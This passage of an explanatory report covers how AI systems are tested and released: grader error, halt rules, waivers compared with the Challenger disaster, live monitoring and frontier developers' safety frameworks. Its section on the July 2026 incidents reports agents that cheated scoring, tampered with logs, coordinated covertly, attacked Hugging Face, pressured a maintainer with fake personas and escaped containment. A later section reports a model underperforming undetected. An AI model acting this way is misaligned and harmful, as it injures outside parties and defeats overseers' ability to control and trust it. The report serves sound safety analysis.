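A measured catch rate may not hold for the next model. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the test replies differ from the human-marked sample, as long as the grader's errors depend only on whether a reply is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail. On a set of biology questions, one AI grader's catch rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 53 percentage points for one model's answers, but by only 18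 for another's. Correcting one model's score with error rates measured on the other can reverse which of the two looks better. The city should remeasure the grader's errors whenever the supplier changes the model.

The human-marked sample must also cover all the groups that matter. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes another way to calibrate AI graders, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from that sample. If the city's clerks mark only English replies, nobody knows how many errors the grader misses in Somali replies.

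### Where judgement remains necessary

No guide specifies which hazards a team should list. Graders may also find behaviour that no criterion covers, such as an assistant advising a tenant to withhold rent. Evidence can also conflict. For example, the invented assistant might get only three of 600 random questions wrong, while a tenants' charity sends in 12 wrong answers about joint tenancies. The charity may have found a serious weakness in a small group, or it may have picked the worst of several hundred attempts.

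Kahneman and colleagues accept that fixed rules work badly for some decisions, including those involving unusual information or several dimensions at once. They also want managers to be able to override a rule in clear-cut cases. For example, the city should hold the release if every criterion is met but someone notices that the emergency team's phone line is dead.

A team can still make such judgements in an orderly way. For the joint tenancies, the city asks four people to write separately how many residents the problem could affect, how bad the consequences would be, what they would do and what evidence would change their minds. The four include a housing adviser and someone who knows how the assistant works. Nobody sees the others' answers until all four have handed theirs in. If their errors are independent, the average of four estimates varies half as much as a single estimate. That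 advantage shrinks if the most senior person speaks first and the others adjust their views.

The four then meet to discuss where they differ. One may know something the others don't, such as how the charity chose its examples. Each may revise their written opinion, but the team files both versions with the reasons for any change. A named official makes the decision, and the file includes any dissent in the dissenter's own words.

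Dissent is most useful when it contains a prediction that can be checked later, such as "I expect at least five upheld complaints from joint tenants within three months" rather than "I'm uneasy about joint tenancies." Kahneman and colleagues argue that professionals become consistent when they get quick, clear feedback, as drivers and chess players do, and that most jobs don't provide it. Comparing old predictions with what happened gives reviewers some of that feedback. If the same kind of conflict recurs, the team can turn its reasoning into a written rule for the next review.

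## What a fail or a danger sign sets in motion

Someone has to act on the graders' results, often after a launch date has been announced. The invented city decides in advance what each result will lead to, because a manager who first considers a failed criterion in launch week will be tempted to call it minor.

### The decision table

In the invented city, the director of benefits, who didn't build or buy the assistant, decides whether to release it. The director has less power after a bad result than after a good one.

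| Result | What happens | Who decides | What goes on file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All criteria passed | Release to a small share of users | The director, who may still refuse | Results, exact versions tested, any dissent |
| One criterion failed | No release; repair and a new test | The director can't release; only the council can grant a waiver | The failure, its cause, the repair, the number of the attempt |
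| One criterion inconclusive | No release; more questions if the protocol allows them | The review team, within the protocol | The score when testing ended and the reason it ended |
| A hazard that no criterion covers | A hold of up to ten working days | Anyone on the team can start the hold; only the director can end it early or extend it | The report, the written opinions, any new criterion |

The worst result governs. An assistant that does brilliantly on entitlement questions can't use that to make up for missed emergencies.

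The last row causes the most argument. Suppose a grader notices that the assistant tells a tenant to withhold rent until the landlord fixes the boiler, which could get the tenant evicted, and no criterion covers such advice. The city allows new criteria at this point but doesn't allow anyone to relax existing ones. The supplier can fairly object that a new criterion changes the rules after the city has seen the results. But the city fixes criteria in advance to stop people from loosening them to get a pass, and a late addition can't help a bad assistant pass, though it can fail a good one.

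### Testing again after a repair

Each new test gives an unacceptable assistant another chance of a false pass. If that chance is 5% per test, the assistant would pass at least one of five tests about 23% of the time. The supplier may argue that each repaired version is a new product and deserves its own test. That is reasonable if the repair works, but if it changes nothing important, the same bad assistant gets another chance to pass. The city can't tell whether the repair worked without running the test.

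One remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a false pass among the attempts. With two attempts at 2.5% each, passing the emergency criterion takes 3,688 clean messages instead of 2,995, and with five attempts at 1% each it takes 4,603. The invented city can't write that many convincing messages, so it allows two attempts at 5% each and tells the council that the combined risk of a false pass is just under 10%. A third attempt requires a council vote and a written account of what has changed.

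The new test also needs new questions. Suppose the assistant handles 1,839 emergency messages and misses the next one. If a developer repairs that one reply and reruns the same messages, the assistant will very probably handle all 1,840, because it has already handled the rest. The missed message goes into the fixed tests but doesn't count towards the verdict.

A repair can break something else, so the assistant then has to meet every criterion again, not just the one it missed. The search criterion alone takes 299 hour-long sessions, and the city would have to repeat them if failing the emergency test later led it to change the system prompt. It therefore runs the emergency test first, because that is the one a good assistant is most likely to miss.

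### When an approval lapses

An approval covers the system that the team tested, in the use for which the team tested it. These are the invented city's rules:

| Change | Effect on the approval |
| --- | --- |
| The supplier replaces the model, even under the same name | Ends; all criteria again |
| Any rewording of the system prompt | Ends; all criteria again |
| A new tool or data source, such as the claims database | Ends; all criteria again, starting with the inspection for disclosure |
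| Yearly update of benefit amounts in the document store | Continues if the assistant passes the frozen questions and new ones on the changed rules |
| A new language, a telephone version or use by another town | Doesn't extend to the new use |
| Ten times as many questions | Ends; the limit for missed emergencies tightens to match |
| A page redesign that moves the emergency number | Suspended until someone checks that residents still see it |
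| Twelve months without any of these | Ends |

Full retesting after every reworded sentence is expensive and will discourage small improvements. The supplier can instead save changes and release them together a few times a year. If something goes wrong between releases, the city can return to the previous version without a new test, provided that version's approval is still in force and its documents are up to date.

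### Waivers and the Challenger launches

A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed even though a criterion was not met. Allowing some waivers makes sense, because a criterion can turn out to be badly written and delay can also do harm. If an organisation forbids them, its staff may instead reinterpret bad results as good ones, which leaves no record. But a formal waiver system can also fail, as NASA's did with the space shuttle's booster joints.

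Crews assembled each of the space shuttle's booster rockets from segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints. In 1982, NASA concluded that it couldn't count on the second ring in a joint to seal if the first one failed, and in March 1983 it waived its requirement for a backup seal. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through one ring and damaged the ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which formally barred it from flying until someone resolved the problem or justified the flight. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Challenger flew next, on 28 January 1986, without any record of a waiver or even of a constraint. A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

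That June, the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan had appointed to investigate, reported that the waivers appeared to have come "at the expense of flight safety". It found that senior managers hadn't known about the constraint, and that no system required every level of management to consider constraints and waivers. On this view, the main fault was that senior managers weren't told about problems.

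In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that Mulloy and his colleagues had followed NASA's rules. After each flight, engineers examined the damage, found a technical reason to call it acceptable, and treated that amount of damage as normal from then on. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. If she is right, telling managers to obey the procedure would not have saved the crew.

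The run of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but by the formula for clean trials, that shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 12% per flight.

The invented city bases its safeguards on this record. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and lifted it himself, so the city requires the council to approve each waiver, on the advice of its auditor, who doesn't answer to the director or the supplier. The constraint had carried over from flight to flight with no change to the joint, so each waiver names the person who must fix the problem. It expires after 30 days, and the assistant then goes offline unless it has met the criterion. Each flight waiver had looked reasonable compared with the last, so applicants must state how many waivers the city has granted for the same criterion and compare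 the result with the original threshold. A second waiver for the same criterion needs a public vote.

These rules slow the drift but can't prevent it, since a council can also get used to voting yes. The city therefore allows no waivers for the emergency and disclosure criteria.

### Halting a test

NASA's launch commit criteria are a good model for halt rules. They list conditions that must hold during a countdown, and a single violation stops it, even if everything else is going well. One weather rule, for example, generally forbids a launch within 30 minutes of lightning less than ten nautical miles from the pad. The launch weather officer needs clear and convincing evidence that no rule is being broken, so a failed instrument can also stop a launch. The officer must also report any other danger, and the launch director may then hold the countdown even though no written rule applies.

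That last provision matters because people can use a fixed list as a reason to ignore what is not on it. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying with the joints colder than 12°C, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. The launch criteria set a lower limit of about −1°C for the air but none for the joints. Mulloy objected that the engineers were proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. The engineers' managers withdrew the advice. The air was at 2°C when Challenger took off, so the launch met the written limit.

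The invented city's tests are far less dangerous, and its list of reasons to stop is short. A test stops at once if a reply contains a real person's details, if the assistant connects to anything outside the test network, or if the logs stop recording. Any tester can stop a test for another reason and explain afterwards. A halted test still counts as an attempt and is scored under the same rules as other unfinished tests, so the team can't use a halt to get rid of a bad score.

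### The test incidents of July 2026

Halt rules matter more when the system under test is an agent that can use tools and reach other computers. Two sets of tests of such agents went wrong in July 2026. In one, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every task. Over the following days they worked together on ways to trick the scoring program, and some tried to tamper with the logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used an unsanctioned message board. According to METR's August report, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly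 to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident two weeks later, during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse to test the limits of what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the task's scope in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

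AISI's staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. But the agents had been acting outside the exercise since 25 July, and the alert came only on the 28th, from general security monitoring that detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into outside systems because of a misconfigured test. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth went undetected for longer than AISI's incident, from January until August, when Anthropic found it in transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

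AISI was also right to stop all the runs, not just the one that triggered the alarm. One agent had left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore no longer independent trials, and each one that continued could have made the next more dangerous.

A trigger should depend on an agent's actions, not on its explanation of them. In Anthropic's four cases, the model had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that excused actions whenever the agent seemed to believe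 they were harmless would have missed much of this.

Evaluators have since tightened their limits. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and set three conditions for resuming them: stricter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI met these conditions about two months later and resumed most of its testing. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI also promised to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, because some of the July prompts had wrongly led agents to believe this was impossible. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

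OpenAI paused some training in August and strengthened its defences, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that they proved insufficient. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then moved this work into offline environments and had its strongest models look for ways out, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes.

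A shutdown procedure therefore needs its own test. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. Containment alone may not be enough, though. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do, and the three days that passed before AISI's alert support her argument.

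### Releasing in stages

A system that passes its review can still fail with real users, so many software companies release a new version to a few of them first. Google's engineers call this canarying in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018). If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail because of it. The engineers compare the new version with the old one over the same period, because comparing this week with last week would mix the new version's effect with everything else that changed. For the benefits assistant, a rent rise between the two weeks could raise the error rate by itself.

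If the new version does worse, the usual response is to roll back to the old version. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) advises engineers to roll back first and look for the cause afterwards. Software can roll back automatically when it can measure the failure, for instance when replies stop arriving. It can't when the assistant gives a wrong deadline, because most programs can't detect that error. Part of the comparison therefore has to wait for clerks to check the replies.

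With AI agents, the stages can limit what the system may do as well as how many people use it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to give agents more autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

Google also uses error budgets. A service with a target of answering 99.9% of requests correctly may fail on 0.1%, and that allowance is its budget. Developers can release changes as long as some of the budget is left. In the workbook's example policy, a team whose service exceeded its budget in the previous four weeks stops all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. This gives developers a reason to care about reliability and avoids arguments about each release.

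The invented city's budget for wrong answers about entitlement would be ten a month, or 0.5% of 2,000. But an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% would exceed ten in about 42% of months by chance. If the city froze changes only at 16 or more wrong answers, that assistant would trigger a freeze in about 5% of months, while one with an error rate of 2% would almost always trigger one. Even then, the acceptable assistant would have a 45% chance of at least one freeze in a year, because each monthly check adds another chance of a false alarm, as peeking at a test's interim results does. The city can accept this risk for a freeze, which only delays changes, but the same rule would be a poor one for withdrawing the assistant.

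*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a method for continuous checking. Its main example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of its assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines. The method releases an answer only if the model's confidence is high enough. To set the cut-off, it runs a separate bet for each of 15 candidates, like the e-processes for ending a test early, and uses the most permissive one whose bet has won enough. If none has, it withholds the answer. In 480 simulated streams of questions and further trials, it was the only one of ten methods to keep its guarantee throughout without refusing to answer. The guarantee has some slack, which shrinks only as more answers are released, so it is weakest just after a launch. It also covers only errors that the automatic check can detect.

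### Alarms on a live system

An alarm on a deployed model usually starts with a second program that scores each reply, or each part of one, for how safe it appears. The simplest rule raises the alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set that threshold with examples that people or another model have already labelled as safe or unsafe. For a target false-alarm rate ε and n safe examples, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies:

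(number of safe examples flagged + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 harmless conversations and a target of 1%, the threshold may flag up to nine of them. This keeps the average false-alarm rate across many such calibrations within 1%. A city that wanted 95% confidence that its own threshold met the target could allow only about four flagged conversations.

The researchers compared this rule with a more complicated monitor that tracks the scores over time and runs a sequential test on them. They tried both on worked solutions to mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful conversations. The simple threshold caught the most failures on one of the harmful sets, while the sequential test caught more on the other and on some of the mathematics. The threshold consistently raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong mathematical solution. One version of the sequential test also exceeded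 its permitted false-alarm rate in some settings. The results come from a few data sets and one family of sequential tests, but they give a small organisation little reason to start with the more complicated method.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies in one set when they used a scoring model trained for the task, but less than 80% in the other set, where they used a general-purpose one. On mathematics, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a dedicated scoring model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the answering model's own confidence caught about half.

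The calibration also assumes that future conversations resemble the labelled ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read a model's internal activity, fixes the threshold and then tests it unchanged on other data. It also defines beforehand what counts as one alarm. The invented city should do the same, or it could count ten low scores in one conversation as ten incidents.

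When failures are rare, even a good alarm system produces mostly false alarms. With 2,000 questions a month and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the city would get about 20 false alarms a month. If the assistant misses 0.1% of its 100 monthly emergencies, it would miss about one every ten months, and the city would get about 200 false alarms in that time. A person therefore has to confirm each alarm before the city withdraws the service, and quickly, because a resident may be waiting.

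### The benefits assistant's release

In the invented city's first emergency test, the assistant handles the first 1,839 messages correctly. In message 1,840, a tenant writes that "the men are coming Thursday to do the locks". The assistant responds by explaining how to report a change of address. Two graders mark the reply as a miss, and the team ends the test.

One miss rules out a pass but isn't enough to prove a fail, so the result is inconclusive and the director can't release the assistant. Stopping there leaves 1,490 messages sealed for the next attempt.

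The cause is an instruction in the system prompt to look for notices, court hearings and bailiffs. The supplier rewrites it to cover any sign that someone may soon lose access to their home. The city's advisers had doubted that they could write many more messages, so the city pays housing advisers in a neighbouring town to write 1,840 new ones, which brings the pool back to 3,330. The delay lasts eleven weeks. In the third week, the mayor asks about a waiver, which the rules don't allow.

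In the second test, the assistant misses nothing. The team leaves out 200 transcripts in which the model's output mentions that the message looks like a test. That leaves 3,130, more than the 3,120 the city needs if its two graders together overlook 4% of failures. The assistant then meets the other three criteria, and the director approves a release to 5% of visitors. The rest keep using the old contact form, which clerks answer.

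At that share, the assistant will receive about 100 questions a month, of which about five will be emergencies. Even if it misses none of them in a month, five cases are far too few to show whether its miss rate is within the 0.1% limit. The small share is more useful for limiting harm to residents. If the assistant missed every real emergency, about five people a month would get a bad reply, instead of about 100 at full release, and they would still have the emergency number at the top of the page.

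To learn more, the city also has the assistant draft replies to the other 95% of enquiries, but only the clerks see these drafts. In three months, this yields about 300 real emergencies in total. If the assistant misses none, the city can be 95% confident that its miss rate on real emergencies is below 1%. That limit is ten times looser than the criterion, but it is based on messages from frightened people rather than from advisers imitating them.

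A single confirmed emergency failure, whether in a reply or in an unseen draft, triggers the halt rule. After each alarm, a duty adviser reads the conversation within the hour. At the 5% stage, the website switches to the contact form without waiting for the adviser, because the city expects only about one false alarm a month. At full release it expects 20, so the assistant will stay on while the adviser checks. After a confirmed miss, the assistant stays off until the supplier has found the cause and the repaired version has passed the review again.

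This rule is stricter than the criterion. An assistant at exactly 0.1% would probably be taken offline at least once in its first year of full use, and one at 0.02% would be taken offline about once every four years on average. The council accepts the interruptions because the clerks can answer the questions in the meantime.

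## How frontier AI developers decide

The invented city could calculate its limit on missed emergencies from the number of lost homes its council would tolerate. The companies that build the most capable AI models also have to guard against disasters that have never happened, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, and nobody knows how likely these are. Most of these companies therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards.

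### Four policies compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of ability it tracks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses thresholds called critical capability levels. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set limits on test scores instead.

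| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) | xAI (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer assesses | Ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Help with chemical and biological weapons, opportunity for sabotage, automated research | Ability in weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Share of restricted requests answered, dishonesty on one benchmark |
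| Form of the threshold | Description, with test scores as a guide | Description, with a few numbers | Description, with test scores as an early warning | Number |
| Who recommends and who decides | A Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leaders decide | Staff experts draft a risk report; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Staff write a safety case; a corporate governance body decides | xAI itself, with a risk owner for each area |
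| What a crossing triggers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger safeguards and an argued case in a risk report | No general release until the governance body accepts the safety case | No release until the score is within the limit |

xAI's limits are the easiest to apply. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise state as true. Two reviewers with the same graded transcripts would calculate the same rates.

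But the limits are loose. If a model answers one restricted request in 20, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model can lie in 49% of the MASK tests and still pass. A measured rate just inside the limit can also be inconclusive, as with the invented city's eight wrong answers in 200 questions.

Descriptive thresholds can stay closer to the harm that people fear, but they leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, uses the High threshold for biology as an example. A model reaches it by giving "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, which could mean help that works for 0.01% of novices or for all of them. The critic is just as worried that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk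 of severe harm, because the framework states no level of assurance. The critic also credits OpenAI with linking tests to safeguards more clearly than in its first framework, and with covering models that cause harm on their own inside the company.

The critic also expects OpenAI's leaders to do what they want, whatever their advisers recommend. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees their decisions. It is less clear how many people now do the assessments behind those decisions. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this.

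Three of the four developers have made exceptions based on what their rivals do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has already released a comparably dangerous system, though it promises to remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

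The argument for such exceptions is that holding back one model prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

### Anthropic's change from fixed levels to argued reports

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain ability, Anthropic would have specified safeguards in place before training the model further or releasing it. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It also required evaluators to repeat their tests every three months, use a set amount of compute for elicitation, and leave a sixfold margin for further scaling before the next threshold.

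Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) lists where the company fell short in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, and evaluators had replaced the tasks the policy named for measuring autonomy. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably more dangerous. The company could identify these shortfalls only because its commitments were specific.

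In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the prespecified tests. Anthropic would instead make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The new version also extended the testing interval to six months. A model's ability to survive and spread without human help, which had triggered stricter safeguards, now triggered only further testing.

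The company then made two smaller revisions in 2025. It withdrew a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching that level, and it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and those that paused will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

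The rewrite also ended the use of safety levels for future models, because Anthropic had found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering how its models could cause a catastrophe, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It says it can't specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may therefore differ greatly.

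Experts at Anthropic write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Outside experts must review some reports.

Defenders of the new policy can point out that fixed tests quickly go out of date. A developer that had to follow a 2023 list of tests in 2026 could pass a dangerous model because the list didn't cover the danger, or hold back a harmless one because the tests had become too easy. A report that sets out the whole argument also gives critics more to examine than a list of scores does.

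Critics can reply that Anthropic has replaced its promise to stop with a promise to explain, and that the people who judge the explanation also run the company. They can add that the policy became less binding as the models became more capable. Anthropic had a reason for each change, but NASA also had a reason for each waiver it granted for the shuttle's booster joints. Unlike NASA's managers, Anthropic announced its changes and published the reasons, so outsiders can follow the changes and judge whether they amount to drift. A second team could have rerun the 2023 tests and compared the results, but it can only read the 2026 argument and decide whether it agrees.

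### The finding that OpenAI could not rule out

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

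- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer adds safeguards unless it can show that a model is not dangerous. OpenAI's rule works this way, so an inconclusive result has the same effect as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. The invented city similarly holds back the assistant after an inconclusive emergency test. Under the opposite rule, a developer would add safeguards only after showing that a model was dangerous, so poor testing would make safeguards less likely. A "cannot rule out" rule also lets a developer act earlier, because doubts about a model's safety arise before there is proof that it is dangerous.

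OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and encryption of the model itself. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, with programs that read the model's written reasoning and call in people to interrupt risky activity.

At about the same time, OpenAI separately paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It held back the largest runs until it had set stricter requirements for them, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats the incident and the finding about Astra as separate developments, though both led to stronger safeguards.

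By 1 September, OpenAI was no longer unsure whether the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that it does, that it is the first model to do so, and that its safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### The evidence that Astra was dangerous

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks. Some of that score may reflect memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously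 unknown flaws.

The second kind came from experts who tested whether Astra could attack real products in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and common research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

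Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still classified the model as Critical, although it could have cited these results as a reason to wait if it had required proof of danger.

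### The safeguards that supported its release

OpenAI had to protect against people who misuse Astra and against Astra acting on its own. For misuse, it trained the model to refuse, added programs that block harmful replies, and limited the most advanced hacking uses to a small group of testers and, later, vetted defenders. It had in effect approved two releases, one to the public and a much riskier one to selected users. In tests with ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an attack that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% when it had the access meant for defenders.

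Without the blocking programs, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI designed the attempts to defeat earlier models, although half of them came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. Four outside red-teaming companies tried to get past the full set of safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search found new methods, and OpenAI added protections against them.

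One test of Astra's own conduct was based on the July break-in. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs. For example, 300 runs without an attempt would support an upper limit of 1% on the rate of attempts, and at that rate about 12 of the 1,200 agents involved in July's incident would have tried. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

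A monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions can also stop a task. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before the monitor reacts, and it doesn't cover every way of accessing Astra. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. The possibility of hidden underperformance does little to weaken the finding that Astra is a capable hacker, because a model can't fake a working attack. It matters more for thresholds that OpenAI judged Astra not to have reached, such as High for AI self-improvement.

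The Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient without a numerical threshold to meet. As the critic of the 2025 framework had noted, OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model, so it seems to have worked out much of the standard for such a model while Astra's release was pending. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that a new version of the framework was already under way in August.

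OpenAI announced the danger before it was sure, interrupted its own work and delayed a valuable product, all under a voluntary policy. This is good evidence that the threshold had some influence on its decisions. It doesn't show whether the safeguards were strong enough, because the people who set the standard in those weeks were also deciding whether Astra met it.

### When tests are too easy to rule anything out

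The "cannot rule out" rule works well as long as a harmless model can still score below the warning level. Once tests become saturated, every new model scores above that level and the rule gives the same result for all of them.

OpenAI's tests of biological ability are close to that point. For the High threshold it uses four sets of questions about laboratory work, each with a warning level based on how well experts did:

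| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols with errors | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting a refusal as a right answer is similarly cautious, and it raises the number of warning levels Astra exceeds from two to three. OpenAI thinks two of these tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It treats Astra as High as a precaution, but leaves open the possibility that studies of people working in real laboratories could change that conclusion.

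Safeguards can also block harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Monitoring also costs money, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%. If a model isn't dangerous, these measures burden users and the company for no benefit, but saturated tests can't show that the model isn't dangerous.

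A developer can then write harder tests, but someone has to set their limits. OpenAI uses four tests for the Critical threshold in biology, three of them new, and Astra exceeded none of the limits. OpenAI describes setting a limit for each new test as difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 experts to do so.

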